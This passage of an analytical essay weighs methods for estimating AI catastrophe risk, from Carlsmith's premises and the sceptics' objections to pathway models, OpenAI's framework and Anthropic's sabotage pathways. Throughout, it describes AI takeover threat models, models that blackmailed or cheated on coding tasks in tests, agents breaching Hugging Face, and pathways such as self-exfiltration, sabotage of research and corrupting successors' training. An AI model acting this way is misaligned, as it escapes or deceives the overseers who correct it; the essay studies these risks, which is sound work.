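He gave the premise about safe systems a probability of only 40 percent, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone used the systems. He also thought that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far short of the defeat of humanity. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

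Carlsmith warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. With low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

The table still helps show where people disagree. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first premise certain, but keeps the other estimates, gets 7.9 percent instead of 5.1. The three premises about power-seeking and its spread matter far more, because together they reduce the total almost tenfold. Someone who thinks like Yudkowsky and Soares might treat the first two premises as certain and give each of the others 95 percent, for a total of 81 percent.

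They could justify those higher numbers by arguing that the later premises also depend on capability. Carlsmith's first premise requires a system that beats the best humans at some important tasks. A system that beat them at nearly everything would be better at hiding its aims from testers and harder to stop. This argument is reasonable for the premise about the defeat of humanity but weaker for the one about motive, because being better at hiding a bad goal does not make a system more likely to have one.

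### Do more steps make the estimate too low or too high?

Yudkowsky distrusts this way of estimating. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (March 2016) is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him an even chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2 percent. By March, Trump had passed four. By Silver's method, his chance of passing the other two was then 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

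Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people forget to update their estimates from one stage to the next. A forecaster judging the fifth stage should assume that Trump has already won the first four, which would mean he is a much stronger candidate than he seemed. People also avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody will go above 80 percent for any stage, multiplying ten stages gives at most 11 percent and twenty gives at most about 1 percent, whatever the subject. There may also be other ways to reach the outcome that skip some of the stages.

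Several commenters on the essay defended the method. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier stages into account. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. One surprising election does not show that it is biased, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

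Carlsmith knew of the problem and tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Multiplied together, these give 4.6 percent. He admitted that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also called his result a lower bound, since AI systems might seek power and cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false.

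The opposite worry is that a long chain of events can seem more probable than it is. Each added detail can make a story more vivid, but can only make it less likely. A reader who finds each of six steps 80 percent likely may come away convinced, although the chance of all six is only 26 percent. Carlsmith felt some of this doubt himself, because the whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go" and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong. He added that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

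Both biases are real, but neither shows whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. It seems more useful to ask whether each step is necessary for the catastrophe. If the catastrophe could happen without a step, that step's probability should not reduce the total probability.

### Many routes to the same end

People who hold the capability view say that very few steps are necessary. They call the danger disjunctive, meaning that any of several routes could lead to it, so blocking one leaves the others open. A conjunctive danger requires a series of things to happen. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) says that the gap in ability is itself disjunctive. For example, an AI system might think much faster than people or be much better at mathematics, and either advantage alone might be enough.

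If there are k independent routes, each with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If ten independent routes to harm each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 percent. A critic could therefore show that each route is unlikely and still be wrong to conclude that the danger is small.

But the routes may not be independent. Suppose all ten need a system whose goals conflict with ours, and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone builds one. The total probability of harm from these routes cannot exceed 10 percent, however many there are. A fault tree would place the routes under an OR gate, then place that gate and the conflicting goal under an AND gate. Assessors of modified crops use the same logic when they stop after finding one step that almost never happens, provided that every pathway to the harm includes that step.

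*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reorganises Carlsmith's argument into a few claims that different pathways might share. These include that systems will know whether they are in training or in use, that some will have goals at odds with ours, and that some of those systems will seek power. Listing many possible weapons or tricks does not make any of these claims more likely. MIRI would answer that training makes the wrong goals very likely and that nobody knows how to prevent this. If so, the argument depends mainly on the premise about goals and much less on the number of routes.

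In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four main ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If powerful systems are built, their goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues say this puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain which of the four will save us and why.

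Suppose any one of four safeguards would be enough to prevent destruction, and each has an even chance of working once the others have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Some pessimists think instead that several things must all go right, such as a technical solution, careful developers, international agreement and enough time. If each of these has an even chance, the chance of survival is about 6 percent and the chance of catastrophe about 94 percent. The individual probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether one success is enough. The AI's intelligence alone does not settle that, because the answer depends on how events would unfold, for example whether a good technical solution would protect people even if a careless developer ignored it.

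### What ability does not supply

Chess also provides the simplest objection to the capability view. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers AlphaZero, a program rated about 3,500, playing without its queen. A pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, and by that measure losing the queen would reduce AlphaZero to about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should win easily. A smaller handicap may not be enough for a human to win. In 2020 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down.

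Under the chess argument, a forecaster can ignore the moves but still needs to know which pieces each side starts with. People now control the power stations, factories, armies and data centres, while an AI system starts as software on somebody else's machines. To predict the winner, a forecaster would need to know what the system could gain access to and what people could take away from it, and both are parts of a pathway.

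Some people reply that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, although chimpanzees are stronger. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power came from large groups that shared knowledge and built up technology over many generations. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can decide a good deal about the AI systems they build.

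AI systems might acquire what they lack. Carlsmith points out that they could form groups and develop technology too, and copying software is much quicker than raising children. They may also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as the agents under evaluation at OpenAI did when they breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026. But people stopped those agents, and breaking into a company's computers is much easier than keeping control of them against every government that wants them back.

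The more convincing answer is that people may hand over the resources themselves. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems, each about as intelligent as a human, control weapons and large parts of the economy. They wouldn't need exceptional intelligence, because there would be so many of them and their owners would already have given them access. They would still need aims that conflict with ours and some way to act together. This is easier to believe than a single highly intelligent program defeating humanity from a borrowed server. It would also be easier to see coming, since somebody has to decide to put each system in charge.

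## The view that AI catastrophe is too speculative to guide policy

Sceptics object to making policy on the assumption that somebody will put millions of AI systems in charge of weapons and factories, which nobody has yet done. The more careful sceptics argue that people who predict an AI catastrophe cannot justify their estimates, and that a government should not restrict a useful technology based on a guess. They do not claim to know that a catastrophe is impossible.

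### If and then

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, first made this objection about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to bring brain implants, superhuman abilities and even immortality, and ethicists had begun to debate who should have access. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, noticed that many of their arguments started with an "if" about a technology that might never exist and ended with a "then" about what people had to do now. Partway through, the ethicists stopped treating the technology as doubtful, a move Nordmann calls "foreshortening the conditional".

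Immortality was one example. If doctors could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts today that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. The duty now applies before the treatment exists, although nothing has made the treatment more likely.

Nordmann also thought that people were wasting scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. He contrasted this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. They did not have to assume any new capability or scientific breakthrough.

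Nordmann made the same complaint about AI. In 2006 Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann took this as a mere-possibility argument, one that relies only on nobody being able to rule something out. That reading seems harsh, because Bostrom asked people to consider a possibility, and they can hardly find out how likely it is without doing so.

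The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. She argued that if ethicists discussed only what was likely to happen, scientists would have no guidance while deciding what to build. Roache thought people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which depends on the stakes as well as the odds. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 lives is worse, on average, than the certain loss of five, because the expected loss is ten.

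This answers the claim that unlikely futures deserve no attention. But the calculation needs a probability, and Nordmann complained that people skip the work of finding one. Hansson later argued in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that philosophers may use unrealistic examples to test a moral theory that is supposed to hold everywhere, but that such examples are harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can divert attention from urgent problems.

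### Estimates without a basis

People debating AI now often attach probabilities to catastrophe scenarios. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Franzen (2026) reported this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

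Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials should disregard these probabilities. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and an estimate provides one only if the forecaster can say where it came from. They think an estimate can come from three sources: past cases, a tested theory or the forecaster's own judgement.

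Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

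A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. No one has recorded an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as energy rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a year and that those with ten times the energy are ten times rarer. An impact with a million times the energy would then happen about once in a million years. Data from nuclear weapons tests help scientists estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

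The method works for asteroids because they obey known physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applied it to terrorism, using records of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Extending the trend to an attack that killed everyone gave a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. But the trend covered a thousandfold range of death tolls, and titotal had to extend it by another factor of ten million. A slight bend in the trend line could make the probability a thousand times smaller. AI forecasters are in a much worse position because they have hardly any cases to extrapolate from, and even 13,000 were too few to settle the question for terrorism.

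That leaves judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | A quarter said this or less | Median | A quarter said this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
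| Superforecasters | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read their reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

How researchers ask the question can matter even more than whom they ask. In a related survey described by titotal, college graduates put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 2 percent. In a follow-up, researchers told people from the same sample that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The lightning example may have lowered these answers, and asking for a percentage may have raised the earlier ones. Experts may hold steadier views than the public, but this survey gives little reason to trust either figure.

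### Could a good record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past successes can make up for a forecaster's inability to explain an estimate, because someone who predicts elections well may still be bad at predicting AI extinction. They also argue that an ordinary track record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Each forecasts a separate set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Under one common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95 percent chance of scoring better.

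That enormous figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters instead answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, the better forecaster would win more than nine times in ten after about a thousand questions under the same scoring rule. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their other point is harder to answer, because a thousand questions about floods and bank failures would not show who understands AI, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

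They suspect the estimates are too high, because people who already think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers or take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. titotal lists biases in both directions, including the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present.

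### Uncertainty does not favour inaction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the danger. A reader who commented on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also suggested that a good policy should help if the risk turns out to be high.

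This reply is persuasive, because allowing development to continue is also a decision made under uncertainty. Some choices are also clear despite the wide range of estimates. If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent, every estimate in the middle half of the AI experts' range, from 0.25 to 12 percent, justifies it. None of those estimates justifies a measure that is worth adopting only above 20 percent. The disagreement matters for measures whose threshold falls within that range, and a ban on advanced AI may well be one of them.

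Another commenter raised a different objection to using a single probability. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the earth if nobody intervenes. For AI, it is unclear what "if nobody intervenes" would mean, because AI exists only if people build it, and companies make it more controllable in the normal course of trying to sell it. An official choosing between two laws also needs to know how much each would reduce the risk, and an estimate of 10 percent does not show that, even if it is right.

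The sceptics' position has developed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it could improve itself. But they expect its effects on society to be limited less by what AI can do than by how quickly people and organisations change. They favour a wide range of defences, of which giving AI systems the right goals is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

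Their case now depends on a claim about how events will unfold that evidence could support or undermine. If companies gave AI systems control of important infrastructure within months, for example, the slowness of organisations would offer much less protection. Resilience is also easier to justify than a ban, because backup power and better defences against hackers are useful whatever the chance of extinction. But resilience would be of little use against a harm from which nobody could recover.

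### Predictions that nothing could refute

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) disputes the argument for catastrophe rather than the numerical estimates. It criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book, especially its claim that training gives AI systems alien values. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

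Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory of what training does to AI systems predict something about existing systems. They do not demand to see a hostile superintelligence first, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what a future superintelligence will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online supplement. They list models that blackmailed people or chose to let someone die in constructed tests, cheated on coding tasks, praised Hitler, flattered users excessively and drove some to delusion. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is recognisably human and rare, the opposite of what one would expect if the models had alien drives. But as one commenter pointed out, a superintelligent person with selfish preferences might also cause a disaster.

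Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. They argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that the results of training are just as unpredictable. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every setting in the AI system directly, so they think it is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. This comparison at least suggests a test, since researchers can measure how closely a system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations follows its training.

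Most AI systems are friendly most of the time, and this is the hardest evidence to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares give it little weight because developers trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone.

How much the friendliness should reassure anyone depends on how differently the two theories predict it. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that today's systems would seem friendly if training had given them alien motives, and a 99 percent chance if it had given them decent ones. Someone who started with even odds and then met a friendly system would lower the chance of alien motives only to

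0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 49 percent

The friendliness therefore gives little reason to favour the optimists over the pessimists. When judging the biscuits, people can also draw on long experience of colleagues, very few of whom turn out to be poisoners, but they have no such experience of superintelligent machines.

### Evidence for a deductive argument

Another commenter on the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the behaviour they describe may appear only in very capable systems. This is a fair answer to a demand for direct observation, but a valid argument is only as credible as its premises. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) clearly sets out the premises of MIRI's case, which are that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong,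 and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous.

If a conclusion follows from several premises, the chance that it is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. Someone who thinks each of these four premises has a 10 percent chance of being false should therefore think the conclusion at least 60 percent likely. If the premise about wrong goals has a 60 percent chance of being false instead, the minimum drops to 10 percent. Evidence for any premise can raise this minimum, even though nobody has observed the conclusion.

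Bensinger and colleagues can cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence for the claim about ability. The system went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing human players in days, but its record does not show what goals a system would have outside a game.

But researchers can test some predictions about goals before a superintelligence exists. If training often produces unintended goals, some systems should act on them when they get the chance. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. The following summer, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, partly because of a misaligned goal. The agents were not trying to kill anyone, and Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that systems sometimes cheat to score well on a task. Still, the breach is a reason not to assume that unintended goals will stay harmless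 or confined to the laboratory.

### What both sides leave unstated

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in academic writing on AI and extinction. They searched two large databases of research journals in September 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers define dangerous AI by comparison with people, and that a considerable number refer to consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. The papers very often calculate when disaster will strike or how probable it is, which Bareis and colleagues think gives guesswork an air of precision. Almost none discuss what advanced AI would need, such as chips, investment and political support. One exception, by the philosopher David Thorstad,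 argues that limits on hardware and research will slow the growth of AI's abilities.

The last finding is the most damaging, because a shortage of chips or money could stop the chain of events. The references to consciousness matter less, since a system could pursue a harmful goal without being aware of anything. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the feared futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence does not establish this, because showing that many papers argue badly does not show that a catastrophe is improbable. They also acknowledge that their databases leave out some of the debate, and much of it takes place on blogs and in books.

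Optimists also rely on unstated premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions they extracted, 76 percent depended on at least one unstated premise. On extinction, where 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 pessimistic, the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology, but not on how fast it will advance or whether people could recover from its failures.

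### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests that some of the disagreement comes from asking for one number when the experts know so little. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a die with three hidden faces. One of the visible faces has a star and the other two are blank, and the problem is to estimate the chance of a star on the next roll.

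You know that one face in six has a star, so your belief, the share of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Only two faces definitely have no star, so the plausibility of a star, everything the evidence has not excluded, is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance. If you guess that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, you get a probability of 1/3. With C for the evidence in favour and N for the evidence against,

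belief = C, plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N)

In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, 250 times lower. Lohn shows that both groups could nevertheless have the same belief:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
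| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these figures, the groups agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it. Lohn invented this split to show that it is mathematically possible. The groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, because the worried group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct.

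Belief and plausibility are still guesses when experts supply them, and combining several experts' estimates creates new difficulties. Suppose one expert assigns a belief of 15 percent to catastrophe and another assigns 20 percent. If both treat the remaining 85 and 80 percent as ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. If both instead treat the remainder as belief that catastrophe will not happen, the combined belief is only 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule.

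High plausibility can also mislead, because even a far-fetched monster has a plausibility of 100 percent if nobody has any evidence about it. Officials who acted on plausibility alone would be accepting a mere-possibility argument, but if they acted on belief alone, they might act too late. Lohn advises them to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the feared outcome. They would probably get better answers by asking about one step at a time, such as whether a system can copy itself to another company's computers, because researchers can test that without waiting for a catastrophe.

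## The view that AI scenarios can be turned into pathways

Researchers can already test whether an AI system can copy itself to another company's computers. Some risk modellers want to break every feared AI harm into questions this narrow, gather evidence on each one and combine the answers, as reactor analysts do with pumps and valves. Like the sceptics, they dislike estimates that nobody can explain, but they want to build better ones.

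### Reactor methods for a system without parts

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that the reactor method needs changes before it will work for AI. An analyst can divide a power station into components and look up how often each one fails, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI system in that way. Developers also keep retraining AI systems, so last year's failure rate may describe a different system. An AI system can also reach a goal in ways its designers never considered, so a fault tree drawn in advance may lack the relevant branch. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

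They therefore replace the list of components with a list of the system's "aspects", such as what it can do, what it knows about and what it has access to. Assessors ask what hazard each aspect could create. For example, a program that writes software creates a different hazard inside a bank, where it has the bank's passwords, than on a student's laptop. The assessors then trace pathways forward from an aspect to the harm and backward from a harm to the aspects that could produce it. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each step, and a workbook combines their estimates into a report card.

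Because there is so little data, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for bands rather than exact figures. A band might cover a factor of ten. This is sensible for a single link, but the bands widen quickly along a chain. Suppose the chances of three successive links, each given the one before, lie between 0.1 and 1, between 0.01 and 0.1, and between 0.001 and 0.01. The chance of the whole chain then lies between

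0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in a million

and

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000

That is a thousandfold range. If the errors are independent, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the middle 95 percent of results spans a roughly ninetyfold range. But an assessor who is too optimistic about the first link may well be too optimistic about the other two, and correlated errors like these make the extremes much more likely.

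The list of aspects should help assessors find hazards they would otherwise miss, although they may still miss some. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample margin for unforeseen risks, which serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's extra row.

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as the combination of scenario building, in which analysts set out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimation, in which they work out how likely and how severe the result would be. People need the estimates to choose between safeguards, and they need the scenarios to account for what nobody has measured. Touzet and colleagues found that most published AI work does only one of the two. The scenarios usually cover a single field, such as biology, and stop before the harm, while the estimates are based on whatever tests are available.

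Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers cannot offer such guarantees, because nobody can prove how a trained system will behave in a new situation. Touzet and colleagues want research into systems whose behaviour people can verify. In the meantime, they suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

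The last step, comparing the total with a fixed limit, is doubtful. The NRC would not let its staff rely mainly on the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities, even though Rasmussen's team had failure records for real pumps, and an AI regulator's total would be much less certain. As with reactors, the method seems better suited to comparing two safeguards for the same system.

### From attack attempts to damage

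Most of Touzet's co-authors work at SaferAI, a research group that in 2025 published nine models of cyber attacks carried out with help from AI. Each model combines a type of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-funded state agencies, with a type of target and a method of attack. The modellers chose the nine combinations with the help of four cybersecurity experts. All nine use the same basic formula:

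yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modellers calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at several steps. They took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and kept only those whose failure would stop the attack. They first estimated every value for attackers without AI, and then how much AI would change each one.

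A model of this kind for criminals who lock small businesses' data and demand a ransom might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of spreading through it | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of locking the data | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks each year | 100 | about 338 |
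| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $20 million | $67.5 million |

In this example, AI more than triples the expected damage, although no single row rises by more than half. Defenders can also use the table to decide what to do, because it lets them estimate the effect of a defense, which they could not do from a score on a hacking test. If they could bring the chance of an attacker getting in back down to 10 percent, the expected damage would fall to $45 million.

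The figures in the right-hand column are the difficult ones to estimate. SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts imagined an attacker with an AI model that could solve test exercises up to a stated level of difficulty, and judged the attacker's chance of completing a particular step. The exercises came from two collections, one of 40 hacking puzzles and one of real flaws that companies had paid people to find. Some experts objected that the exercise had little to do with the step they were judging. Reactor analysts had more direct evidence, because they based their failure rates for pumps on data from actual pumps.

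SaferAI's models also treat the values as independent. But if attacks became three times as profitable, more criminals would probably carry them out, and businesses would spend more on defence. If the number of groups in the example doubled in response, the damage would be $135 million. If businesses instead halved the attackers' chance of getting in, it would be about $34 million. These reactions could change the estimate as much as anything in the table, and the modellers acknowledge that their method does not yet capture them well.

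### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

AI companies have to decide which scenarios need safeguards now and which need more research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the existence of a pathway one of the tests. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm |
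| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it |

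The first criterion requires only that someone can state the chain, without having to show that it is likely. Three areas met all five criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI set capability thresholds at which it would need stronger safeguards.

OpenAI placed five other areas in "research categories": long periods of autonomous action, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It explained that its threat models for autonomous action and replication were not mature enough for it to track those risks. Nuclear weapons are on the list because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study it.

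A risk can therefore be left off the top list because nobody can test for it, however dangerous it is. OpenAI reduces this problem by attaching some duties to the research categories. For example, once a model reaches a high level in any tracked area, the company requires a report on the safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

OpenAI also seems to have applied the first criterion unevenly. It describes the danger of self-improvement as a rapid acceleration with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which gives the first steps of a pathway but not the later steps that end in harm. The pathway for autonomous replication is at least as specific, in which a system survives, acquires resources, resists shutdown and commits crimes that add up to severe harm. Self-improvement may still deserve closer tracking because it could make every other danger arrive sooner, but that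 is an argument from capability, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares make, and it does not require a complete pathway.

Parts of the framework have since become outdated. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards because its agents had breached Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached Critical, its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

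OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had listed this capability as an assumption in April 2025, and less than a year and a half later tests had shown that this link in the chain was real.

### What the law requires

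Lawmakers now also expect developers to describe how severe harm could happen. Touzet and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes how it complies with this code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. According to OpenAI, the Californian law requires developers to document their procedures for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report some safety incidents.

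OpenAI uses one definition to cover both sets of rules. It includes "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The financial limit is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. The word "foreseeable" could lead to the same argument that American agencies and courts have had about environmental reviews, since a company could call a harm unforeseeable because nobody has worked out the steps that would lead to it.

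The legal document also covers more risks. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit the criteria. The legal document includes it as "harmful manipulation", alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three but is still working out how to assess manipulation.

OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for loss of control. The lowest is a model that can deceive people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests, and the highest is one that outperforms the best human experts and that monitoring cannot reliably control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

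Two of OpenAI's practices are stricter than requiring proof of danger. It sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it has no direct evidence of this but cannot rule it out. When it accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. This record resembles a risk hypothesis because, if the company publishes it, outsiders can see in advance what would prove the company wrong.

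### Anthropic's eight pathways

The most detailed lists of AI pathways come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February considers what could happen if a powerful organisation relied heavily on a model that tampered with its work. The company listed eight pathways:

| Where the harm begins | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | The model does poor work across the board, or sabotages particular projects |
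| Future models | It leaves hidden weaknesses in code, or corrupts the data used to train its successors |
| Control of the model | It copies itself out of the company and operates alone, or keeps running inside without permission |
| Other organisations | It sabotages research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government |

Most of these pathways only raise the chance of a later disaster. Anthropic gives the example of a model that makes a global catastrophe 50 percent more likely. If that catastrophe had a 2 percent chance of happening, the sabotage would raise that to 3 percent. The harm from sabotage therefore also depends on a second chain of events leading to the disaster, which has its own gaps.

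In February Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as "very low but not negligible". It had found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, and it did not think the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the tests. It also rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low but with substantial uncertainty.

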